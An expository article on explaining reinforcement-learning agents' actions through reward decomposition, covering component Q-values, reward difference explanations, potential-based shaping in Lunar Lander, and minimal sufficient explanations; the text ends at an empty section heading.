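# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's action by the Q-values of its reward types

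## What a Q-value says about an action, and what it hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents estimate the reward that will follow each available action, known as the action's Q-value, and take the action with the highest one. Reward decomposition helps explain these choices by splitting the reward into meaningful types, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, and keeping a separate estimate for each. A person can then see how much of each type the agent predicts from an action.

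### From rewards to Q-values

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the surroundings are in some state $s$. For a racing car, the state might be its position, its speed and the locations of any obstacles. The agent takes an action $a$, such as steering left. It then receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a single number that may be negative, and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

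An action can lead to rewards long after the agent takes it, so the agent tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) defines the return as a discounted sum, in which the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. A reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 9.70 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

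The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking that action now and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad s_0=s,\; a_0=a.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over all chance outcomes, given that $\pi$ makes every choice after the first action. The first action need not be the one $\pi$ would have picked, so actions that the agent passes over also have Q-values. Each Q-value depends on the policy's later choices. For example, steering left into a bend in the same state has a much lower Q-value if the policy then fails to brake in time than if it does brake in time.

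In every state, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest total Q-value. If the Q-values are those of the best possible policy, acting greedily reproduces that policy. In practice, the agent has only estimates of these values, learned from experience. In large problems, a neural network computes the estimates, taking a description of the state as input and returning one number per action.

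### One number, several possible reasons

Q-values rank the actions, and the distance between two of them shows how strongly the agent favours one, but they don't show why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a car that swerves in a racing game. The car may have swerved to get closer to the goal, which brings reward, or to avoid an obstacle and the penalty for a crash. Swerving has the highest Q-value in both cases, so someone who sees only the Q-values cannot tell which reason applied.

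*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) gives a second example. An agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others, and a strike ends the game. In one state, moving right has the highest Q-value. That value doesn't show whether the agent is heading for a particular fruit or avoiding an area where lightning is frequent, because a single Q-value, in the paper's words, "compresses the knowledge about the problem into a single value". Someone who has only the Q-values can say that the preferred move should bring more reward, but that is true of every greedy choice and doesn't explain this one in particular.

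### Which question an explanation answers

A local explanation covers one choice in one state, such as why a car swerved at a particular moment. A global explanation describes the agent's behaviour as a whole, for instance through a set of rules or a selection of revealing scenes. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, class reward decomposition as local and add that local explanations provide no information about what an agent does in other contexts. For example, learning that the crash penalty decided the car's choice at one bend doesn't tell someone how the car drives on an empty straight. Explanations can also have a scope between these two. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, list requests to explain an action, a trajectory (one run of states and actions) or an entire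 policy, and propose adding the explanation of a behaviour, meaning a pattern of actions across many episodes.

Even a local question can be ambiguous. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to one another, reports that people usually ask why something happened rather than an alternative they expected. Philosophers call the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works well if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

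The same difficulty arises with the swerving car. Suppose braking would also have avoided the obstacle. The crash penalty then explains why the car swerved rather than drove straight on, but it hardly explains why the car swerved rather than braked. It may have swerved because braking would have taken longer. The foils are at least easy to find when an agent has few actions. In the highway simulator Septon and colleagues used, the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or stay as it is, so any choice has four foils.

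Miller gives a practical reason for preferring contrastive questions, taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton. They are often easier to answer, because the answer needs only the differences between fact and foil, not the causes they share. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some questions about plain facts come from curiosity and call for a full causal explanation.

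The user study *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy, at least when they were of reasonable size, were often preferred to contrastive ones and never did worse. The study covered whole policies, so it is only indirect evidence about explaining single choices, but size matters there too. With three reward types, a full list of the agent's predictions for two actions has six numbers, which a person can read at a glance. With a dozen types, there is a stronger case for showing only the differences.

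The contrastive question also suits a greedy agent because the agent chooses by comparing actions and taking the one with the highest Q-value. "Why this action?" can still be usefully answered with what the agent predicts will follow from it. But a prediction of large rewards does not explain the choice if the agent predicted the same rewards for every other action.

### Splitting the reward

The information needed for a better explanation often exists before training starts. Erwig and colleagues observe that a reward's designer has to consider the separate circumstances in which the agent should gain or lose reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward was the sum of more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. Ordinary training code adds such quantities together and passes only the total to the agent.

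Reward decomposition keeps them apart. Let $C$ be the set of reward types. At each step the agent receives a list, or vector, with one entry $R_c(s,a)$ for each type $c$, and the entries add up to the old reward:

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}R_c(s,a).$$

The agent still tries to maximise the total reward, and the reward types record where that total comes from.

Each reward type $c$ has its own Q-value, the component value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. It is defined as above, with $R_c$ in place of $R$, as the expected discounted sum of future rewards of type $c$ alone, after action $a$ and under policy $\pi$. It therefore depends on how often and how soon those rewards are expected, as well as on their size. In Septon and colleagues' version of Ms. Pac-Man, a normal pill is worth 1, a power pill 5 and a blue ghost between 20 and 160. The agent trained on these unmodified rewards still concentrated on normal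 pills, because the maze holds so many of them.

The component values add up to the ordinary Q-value, and the proof takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{c}R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\\
&=\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{c}Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line expresses the reward as the sum of its types. The second uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Van Seijen and colleagues made this argument for a policy that picks actions at random, but no step depends on that, so it holds for any fixed policy as long as all types share one discount factor.

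The reward types do not have to be independent of each other either. A crash may end the race, and with it all further reward for progress, but the component values still add up to the total Q-value. The dependence does affect how to interpret them, because the component value for crashes contains only the crash penalty. The progress that the car loses by crashing lowers the component value for progress.

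We can tell the two explanations of the car's action apart by looking at the Q-value for each reward type. The invented numbers in this table describe two cars that have identical total Q-values and therefore make the same choice.

| | Progress | Crash penalty | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car, swerve | 14 | −2 | 12 |
| First car, straight on | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Second car, swerve | 13 | −1 | 12 |
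| Second car, straight on | 15 | −6 | 9 |

The first car swerves to make more progress and accepts a slightly higher expected crash penalty. The second gives up some progress to lower its expected crash penalty. In both cases the total Q-values are 12 and 9.

Real charts can be harder to read. Erwig and colleagues split the reward of their fruit collector into nine types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. The chart of these components made it easy to see why moving right was better than moving down, since it had a higher expected reward from almost every fruit and a lower risk of lightning. The same chart didn't make clear why moving right was better than moving up, and they went on to subtract one action's component values from the other's.

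### All the parts must describe one policy

The proof keeps the policy $\pi$ fixed throughout, and the result fails otherwise. For example, an agent may be one step from a junction where the left road leads to treasure worth 10 and the right road to gold worth 8, and it can't reach both. Without discounting, the best policy turns left, so under that policy driving up to the junction has a component value of 10 for treasure and 0 for gold, for a total of 10.

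Now suppose that each component value is calculated under the policy that is best for its own reward type. The treasure component is still 10, but the gold component becomes 8, because an agent that cared only about gold would turn right. Their sum is 18, but no route earns that much. From an explanation based on these figures, the user would learn that the agent is approaching the junction partly for the gold, when it is about to turn the other way.

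Van Seijen and colleagues note that the sum of the separately optimal Q-values differs from the Q-value of the best overall policy, and that acting greedily on that sum does not in general give the best policy. They accepted this drawback in exchange for faster learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that it is more serious for an explanation, because component values that do not belong to the policy the agent follows can mislead the user even where the agent performs well. Checking that the component values add up to the total does not reveal this problem, because when an agent chooses by their sum, the total matches by construction, whichever policies the components describe.

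### A short history

The technique predates its use for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) used it to build a complex agent out of simpler ones. Each subagent had its own reward function and learned its own Q-values. A central arbitrator added up these values for each action and took the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars considered this better than designs in which subagents only recommend actions. Whether the whole agent behaved optimally depended on the subagents' learning rule.

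Van Seijen and colleagues split the reward into types to make learning faster. The Q-value for one narrow reward often depends on only a few features of the state, so a network can learn it more easily than the Q-value for the total reward. On a grid with ten possible fruit locations, they gave each location its own reward type, and their agent learned clearly better than a standard deep Q-network built on the same network. On Ms. Pac-Man, their agent scored above human level. They did not intend the separate Q-values for human readers, and a person would have little reason to look at ten of them, one for each possible fruit location.

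In 2018, Erwig and colleagues put decomposed Q-values to a new use, which was to let programmers check what their programs had learned. In these programs, the programmer leaves some decisions open for reinforcement learning to settle. Erwig and colleagues noticed that their setting is the same as Russell and Zimdars's with subagents replaced by reward types, and they adopted the same learning algorithm. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, extended the idea to reinforcement-learning agents in general and asked which learning rules produce component values suitable for explanations.

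### Among other methods of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them first by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. It divides the methods for single actions into two groups. The larger group, with 54 works, identifies which features of the state led to the choice, often by marking the important pixels of an image in a saliency map. The other group, with 31 works, justifies the action by its expected outcome. Ten of these express the outcome as reward, and eight of those ten use reward decomposition.

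The earlier *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) instead puts reward decomposition under "learning process and MDP", together with methods that trace behaviour back to training experiences or to parts of the Markov decision process, such as the reward function. Saulières's placement fits the user's question better, since the user asks about one action. The earlier survey's placement is a useful reminder that the answer comes in terms of the reward function, which someone has to divide into types before the agent starts to learn.

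That early start is also the main argument for using this method over saliency maps. Analysts usually compute saliency maps after training, and Septon and colleagues caution that the maps may not faithfully reflect how the agent decides. Component values, by contrast, are the numbers the agent adds up to choose an action.

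## Comparing two actions type by type

Reward bars chart what the agent expects from one action, with a bar for the component value of each reward type. A reward difference explanation (RDX) helps explain why the agent chose one action over another by charting the difference between their component values for each type.

### From bars to differences

Juozapaitis and colleagues define the RDX of two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in a state $s$ by subtracting one list of component values from the other. The entry for reward type $c$ is

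$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2).$$

A positive entry is an advantage of $a_1$ over $a_2$, and a negative entry is a disadvantage. If the entry is zero, the agent expects the same amount of that type from both actions. For the two invented cars that swerve instead of driving straight on, the subtraction gives:

| Swerve minus straight on | Progress | Crash penalty | Q gap |
|---|---|---|---|
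| First car | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Second car | −2 | +5 | +3 |

The last column is the Q gap, the difference between the total Q-values of the two actions. The entries of an RDX always add up to it, because the component values of each action add up to that action's Q-value:

$$\sum_{c}\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a_1)-\sum_c Q_c(s,a_2)=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2).$$

A reward bar and the matching RDX entry can have opposite signs. The second car's component value for crashes is −1 if it swerves, so the bar points down. The value is −6 if it drives straight, so the RDX entry for swerving over driving straight is −1 − (−6) = +5. Someone who saw only the reward bars for swerving might think the crash penalty was a small drawback of swerving, when the car swerves to reduce that penalty.

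Swapping the two actions flips the sign of every difference in the RDX. The RDX of $a_1$ and $a_3$ is the sum of the RDX of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and that of $a_2$ and $a_3$. If an agent has four actions, comparing its choice with each of the three alternatives is therefore enough to calculate the remaining comparisons. In the interface that Juozapaitis and colleagues built, the user steps through a recorded run, stops at a state and picks two actions to compare.

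### Size and sign

A reward type's quantitative contribution is the size of its component value or difference, in units of discounted reward. The second car's +5 means that swerving lowers its estimate of the expected discounted loss from crashes by five points. Because this is a difference in expected value, it would be the same whether swerving was sure to avoid a 5-point scrape or made a 100-point crash five percentage points less likely.

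The size of an entry is best judged against the other entries or the Q gap, because multiplying all rewards by ten makes every entry ten times as large without changing the agent's choices. Entries can have opposite signs, so a single entry can be larger than the whole Q gap. For the second car, the crash penalty accounts for 167% of the Q gap and progress for −67%.

The qualitative contribution of a type is whether it counts for or against the action, and whether it belongs to the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which is built on the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Naming the largest advantage is also qualitative, since it uses the order of the types but not the amounts. Such descriptions are easy to put into words, but they treat an advantage of 0.001 the same as one of 5 if each is the largest in its comparison.

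### A robot that picks up coloured cubes

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, applied both charts to a simulated robot arm with a suction gripper. Cubes and bowls in the colours of the rainbow lie on a table, and the arm should pick up the cubes in a set colour order. The reward has two types. The shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour reward rises in equal steps from red to purple and is 1/5 for orange.

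An action in this task is a complete attempt to pick something up at one pixel of the camera image. Lu and colleagues preferred this to small arm movements because a movement to the left could be the start of a reach for any of several objects. Each reward type has its own neural network, which produces a map with a component value for every pixel. The agent adds the maps and chooses the pixel with the highest total.

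The image has 320 by 160 pixels, so each choice has 51,199 possible foils, too many to go through. For each reward type, Lu and colleagues select the pixel with the highest component value as the foil. In the example below, pixel A has the highest value for colour and pixel B the highest for shape. The differences in the last two rows are recalculated from the values above them.

| | Colour | Shape | Total |
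|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pixel (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Pixel A (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Pixel B (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Selected minus A | −0.020 | +0.090 | +0.070 |
| Selected minus B | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

The agent preferred the selected pixel to A because of shape, by a small margin, and to B because of colour, by a larger one.

The signs of the differences in this example carry little information because the choice of foils determines them. Pixel A has the highest colour value in the image, so the selected pixel cannot score higher on colour. But the selected pixel has the higher total, and there are only two types, so it must score higher on shape. By the same reasoning, it must score higher than B on colour. The signs will follow this pattern in any scene where the three pixels differ, and only the sizes of the differences show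 how close the decision was.

The sizes also show how much the reward weights would have to change to reverse the decision. Lu and colleagues point out that a designer can give a property more weight by scaling up its reward. An earlier version of their paper sets the discount factor to 0, so each component value predicts the reward from that one grasp. Doubling the shape reward should therefore double the shape values. The selected pixel would stay ahead of B until shape had about 2.4 times its present weight (0.540 divided by 0.229), and ahead of A unless shape had less than about 0.22 times its present weight.

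The shape values are puzzling because all three pixels lie on cubes. With no discounting of later rewards to consider, a successful grasp of any cube earns a shape reward of exactly 1, yet the predictions are 0.516, 0.426 and 0.745. The two blue cubes also earn the same colour reward. The agent may have learned that a grasp is more likely to fail at some pixels than at others, or its estimates may be wrong. The RDX correctly shows that the agent estimated a higher shape value for the selected pixel, but a user could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the object at A has the wrong shape.

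### Checking the sum

The entries of an RDX must add up to the Q gap, so readers can check a published comparison by adding them. In the table, the differences for A, −0.020 and 0.090, add up to its Q gap of 0.070, and those for B, 0.540 and −0.229, add up to its Q gap of 0.311.

The check is useful because numbers are often copied several times, by people or software, before they reach a reader. Lu and colleagues' printed table is correct, but a copy extracted from the PDF by software has −0.09 instead of 0.09 and −0.279 instead of −0.229. Those errors change the sums to −0.11 and 0.261, which are too far off for rounding to explain.

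Changing −0.229 to −0.279 exaggerates a disadvantage but doesn't change the explanation, which is that the agent accepted a somewhat lower value for shape to get a much higher value for colour. The lost sign is a worse mistake because it makes the selected pixel look inferior to A on both colour and shape, and a greedy agent would never choose such a pixel.

The check also reveals a missing reward type, because the sum is then off by that type's difference. It can't detect errors that leave the sum unchanged, such as two types with swapped labels, or component values that belong to the wrong policy.

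### From numbers to sentences

Lu and colleagues distinguish two questions a user might ask. The "shallow" question is why the agent chose an action, and the contrastive question is why it preferred that action to another. They answer both with charts and with sentence templates that a program can fill in.

For the shallow question, the template names the object with the highest Q-value and the reward type with the largest component of that value. In the example, the answer might be "The blue cube has the highest Q-value in the scene, and its colour contributes most." For the contrastive question, the template separates the types that favoured the choice from those that did not, as in "In contrast to the red cube, the blue cube is chosen due to its colour, not due to its shape."

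The contrastive sentence leaves out the sizes of the differences, so a narrow decision sounds the same as a clear one. The words "not due to its shape" are also ambiguous, because they fit both a case in which the two objects have equal shape values and this case, in which the agent accepted a lower shape value to get a higher colour value. A user who wants to know what the agent gave up needs to tell these cases apart.

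Lu and colleagues also prompted an early 2023 version of ChatGPT with the same numbers. The prompt described the task and the two kinds of question, then listed the component values, totals and differences, so the model had no arithmetic to do. ChatGPT answered the shallow question by saying that the selected pixel had the highest overall Q-value, which is true of every greedy choice. Its contrastive answer was better than the template's. It gave the higher colour value as the reason for preferring the selected pixel to B, and added that B had the higher shape value. These are single examples, and Lu and colleagues did not count how often the answers were right or test whether users understood them.

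Lu and colleagues measured how well the agents performed at grasping and in a task where a simulated aircraft looks for a flat, coloured landing spot. The agent with separate component values made the best possible choice in about 91% of grasps, compared with 88% for an ordinary agent trained on the summed reward. In the landing task, each agent chose one spot in each of ten runs, and both scored nine out of ten. Lu and colleagues infer that the explanations are reliable "to a certain extent".

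That inference is weaker than it looks, because performance depends only on the totals. Moving 0.2 from an action's colour value to its shape value would change the explanation but not the agent's choices or success rate. The results do show that splitting the reward did not make the agent worse at these tasks.

### Why the tallest bar need not be the reason

The shallow template treats the type with the largest component value as the main contributor to the choice. For the selected pixel, this is colour, at 0.557. Colour is why the agent preferred that pixel to the red cube, but it counted slightly against the pixel in the comparison with the other blue cube. One set of reward bars can't correctly explain both comparisons, because the bars stay the same when the foil changes.

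Another of Lu and colleagues' scenes has the same problem. The agent chose a blue cube, and the main foils were a purple bowl and a green cube. Shape had the taller bar, and it explains well why the agent did not choose the bowl. It explains poorly why the agent did not choose the green cube, which has the right shape but a different colour.

Each reward bar may contain an amount that is the same for every action in the state. Adding 100 to one type's component value for all actions makes that type's bars much taller but doesn't change the choice or any RDX entry. This can easily happen in practice, for example when a machine that never stops running earns one point per time step whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, the component value for those points is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ for every action. Its bar may be by far the tallest on the chart, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer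 one action to another.

Looking for the largest component value is also a bad way to find important penalties. A component value of −50 could determine the choice but would still rank below +1. This problem doesn't arise for Lu and colleagues because their rewards are never negative.

Side-by-side reward bars for both actions contain all the information in the RDX, but the reader has to subtract by eye, which is hard when two tall bars differ only slightly. The RDX discards whatever the two actions have in common, so someone who sees only the differences can't tell whether the agent expects both actions to end in a safe landing or both to end in a near-certain crash.

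### Shaping rewards can give tall bars and no difference

Some rewards produce equal bars by design. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, for instance by paying it for each step towards a goal. Badly chosen extra rewards can change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form that avoids this. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, they start from a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

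$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Any other kind of added reward can make the agent learn a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The literature on shaping uses this result to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues do not apply it to explanations, but its consequence for reward bars takes only a short calculation. Let the shaping reward be a reward type of its own, and let the episode end after $T$ steps in state $s_T$. The component value of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

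$$\begin{aligned}
Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)\big]-\Phi(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The sum collapses because the potential of each state along the way is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the same formula for the return of a single run. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s)$ remains, which depends on the current state but not on what the agent does there or later. The reward bar therefore has the same height for every action, and the RDX entry is zero.

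For example, suppose a robot is 4 metres from its goal, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and $\gamma=0.9$. On the direct route, the robot moves to a distance of 2 metres and then to the goal. Its shaping rewards are 2.2 and 2, and their discounted sum is $2.2+0.9\times 2=4$. On a detour, it first moves away to 5 metres, then to 2 metres, then to the goal. Its shaping rewards are −0.5, 3.2 and 2, and their discounted sum is $-0.5+2.88+1.62=4$. The later rewards on the detour fully offset the negative reward for moving away, so both routes have the same sum.

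The robot's shaping bar is therefore 4 for both first steps. If the designer measured distance in centimetres, both bars would be 400, and shaping would still give the robot no reason to prefer either route. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the best policies stay the same even if the potential is incorrect.

Shaping can still help an agent that is learning. Early on, the robot has no good estimates of later rewards, so it prefers an immediate reward of 2.2 to one of −0.5 and moves towards the goal. An RDX from this stage may contain a real preference based on shaping, which disappears once the estimates are accurate. For a fully trained agent, a nonzero RDX entry for shaping measures estimation error, so it is a convenient test of the component values.

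All this holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. They apply the same condition to episodes that a time limit cuts short. If the final potential is not zero, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ is left over. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this term depends on where the episode ends and can change which policy is best.

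### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards influenced an agent's choices in Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a small spacecraft. At each step, the agent fires the main, left or right engine, or does nothing. The researchers split the reward into a crash penalty, a bonus for landing safely, fuel costs for the main and side engines, and four shaping rewards based on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and its legs' contact with the ground.

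Two of their agents learned to land safely and consistently, but the shaping rewards almost entirely determined these agents' choices. When the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing in a typical state near the landing pad, they expected avoiding a crash to matter most. Instead, speed and distance from the pad dominated the explanation. The crash penalty, landing bonus and fuel costs hardly mattered, there or at most other points they examined. They warn developers to watch for this, since the aim is ultimately to optimise the task's own reward.

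This seems to contradict the derivation, by which shaping rewards should drop out of every comparison. The explanation may lie in the simulator's code. In the standard version, *lunar_lander.py*, the potential is

$$\Phi(s)=-100\,d-100\,v-100\,|\theta|+10\,\ell,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pad, $v$ the speed, $\theta$ the angle of tilt and $\ell$ the number of legs on the ground. The shaping reward is $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, without the factor $\gamma$. The last step is also unusual. When the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, the code discards that step's reward and substitutes −100 or +100. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the simulator's current documentation, confirms that this amount replaces the step's reward and is not added to it.

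*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives the same formula and calls it potential-based shaping. Because the formula omits $\gamma$, that term is accurate only for an agent that does not discount, but Juozapaitis and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99.

The earlier robot example shows the effect of each departure. The table gives the component value for shaping on both routes, again with $\gamma=0.9$.

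| Shaping reward | Direct route | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With $\gamma$, every step counted | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Without $\gamma$, every step counted | 3.80 | 3.32 | +0.48 |
| With $\gamma$, last step discarded | 2.20 | 2.38 | −0.18 |
| Without $\gamma$, last step discarded | 2.00 | 1.70 | +0.30 |

Either change is enough to make the bars unequal. The bottom row corresponds to Lunar Lander, and its general formula has a simple meaning. For an episode that ends after $T\ge 2$ steps, rearranging the sum gives

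$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)+\gamma^{T-2}\Phi(s_{T-1})\Big]-\Phi(s).$$

The weights on the future potentials sum to 1, so the expression in brackets is their weighted average, and the component value is that average minus the potential of the present state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps to go, about 63% of the weight is on states along the way and 37% on the last state before the end. An action that brings the craft closer to the pad, slows it down or levels it sooner therefore has a higher component value for shaping, even if the landing is the same.

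In the standard simulator, shaping rewards can give even a perfectly trained agent a real reason to prefer one action, so the finding of Juozapaitis and colleagues doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates were faulty. But this conclusion rests on the standard code. They modified the simulator slightly to separate the reward types, and their paper does not give the formula for the shaping rewards. One could test this directly by training one agent with the standard shaping and another with the corrected form, then comparing their RDXs. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* would make this easier because it already reports the shaping reward separately from the fuel penalties and the reward for landing or crashing.

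The landing bonus and the crash penalty probably play a small part because a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after the first action. Each step in Lunar Lander lasts a fiftieth of a second, and a skilled agent can normally recover from one bad step. Suppose the craft will land in 30 steps, with a 99% chance of success if it fires the engine now and 98% if it does nothing. The bars for the landing bonus are then about 74.0 and 73.2. They may be the tallest on the chart, but they differ by less than 1, and so do the bars for the crash penalty. If firing the engine raises the average future potential by 6 points, shaping accounts for most of the difference between the two actions, even though the agent expects most of its reward from landing safely.

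Shaping is also probably more than a training aid in this task. Gymnasium counts an episode as solved at 200 points. The landing bonus provides 100 and fuel penalties only subtract, so at least 100 points must come from shaping. The craft also receives the landing bonus whether it comes to rest on or off the pad, and only the shaping reward for distance encourages it to land on the pad. If a developer put the shaping rewards into the form that leaves the best policy unchanged, those rewards would disappear from the RDX of a well-trained agent, and the agent would have no reason to aim for the pad.

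## The shortest sufficient set of reasons

The RDXs of the two cars and the cube-picking robot are easy to read because they have only two entries each. With nine types, as in the fruit collector, the reader has to find the large entries, add up each side and check which side is larger. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that so many reasons can overwhelm a person. They propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), a short extract from the RDX that is still enough to justify the agent's preference. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) also uses the MSX because the RDX grows with the number of types.

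### From six reasons to three

The definition starts from the RDX of the preferred action $a_1$ over another action $a_2$. The total disadvantage $d$ is the sum of everything that counts against $a_1$, written as a positive number:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|.$$

The set MSX⁺ contains the fewest reward types whose differences add up to more than $d$:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d.$$

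Here $|M|$ is the number of types in $M$. If the agent prefers $a_1$, such a set always exists. The Q gap is the sum of all advantages minus $d$, so a positive gap means the advantages together exceed $d$.

The other half of the MSX shows why a smaller set would not have done. The just-insufficient advantage $v$ is what remains of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

$$v=\sum_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in \mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c.$$

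Taking out any other member would leave the same amount or less. The set MSX⁻ contains the fewest disadvantages that together outweigh $v$:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v.$$

Suppose a self-driving delivery van chooses the ring road over the town centre, with these invented differences:

| Punctuality | Crash penalty | Comfort | Fuel | Tolls | Tyre wear | Q gap |
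|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +3 | +1 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +2.7 |

The total disadvantage is $d=5.5+0.5+0.3=6.3$. Punctuality alone contributes only 5, but punctuality and the crash penalty together contribute 8, so they form MSX⁺. Removing the smaller of the two leaves $v=5$. Fuel alone, at 5.5, exceeds this, so MSX⁻ contains only fuel. This reduces the six reasons to three, which fit in one sentence: "The van takes the ring road because the gains in punctuality and safety together outweigh all the disadvantages combined, and neither gain alone would make up for the extra fuel."

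With only two reward types, one favoring the action and one opposing it, the MSX is no shorter than the RDX. For the second car, which swerves to avoid a crash and loses some progress, the MSX contains both entries of the RDX.

### Why taking the largest first works

Juozapaitis and colleagues compute MSX⁺ greedily. They sort the advantages from largest to smallest and add them in that order until the total exceeds $d$. To find MSX⁻, they sort the disadvantages the same way and add them until the total exceeds $v$.

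This greedy procedure always finds a smallest sufficient set, although greedy procedures often miss the best solution. If it stops after $k$ advantages, the $k-1$ largest were not enough, and no other $k-1$ advantages have a larger sum. Every sufficient set therefore has at least $k$ members. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, use this argument for linear classifiers, which label a case by adding up weighted features. They look for the fewest features that guarantee the label whatever values the other features take.

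Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, had already proved the result. They start from any smallest set and replace its members one by one with the largest available items, which never lowers the total. They also explain why sorting is enough. Reaching a required total with the lowest combined weight is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no fast general method is known when items differ in weight. Here each reason has the same weight, because each adds one item to the list.

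Sorting is no longer enough when a set has to pass more than one threshold. Fernandes and Rocha also study classifiers that can leave an input unlabeled when its score falls in a middle range. A set of features that explains this outcome must keep the score between two limits, and Fernandes and Rocha use integer programming to find the smallest such set. A similar difficulty would arise if a single set of reward types had to justify an action against several foils. A type can count for a lot against one foil and very little against another, so no single order would work for all the foils.

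### Ties and other short lists

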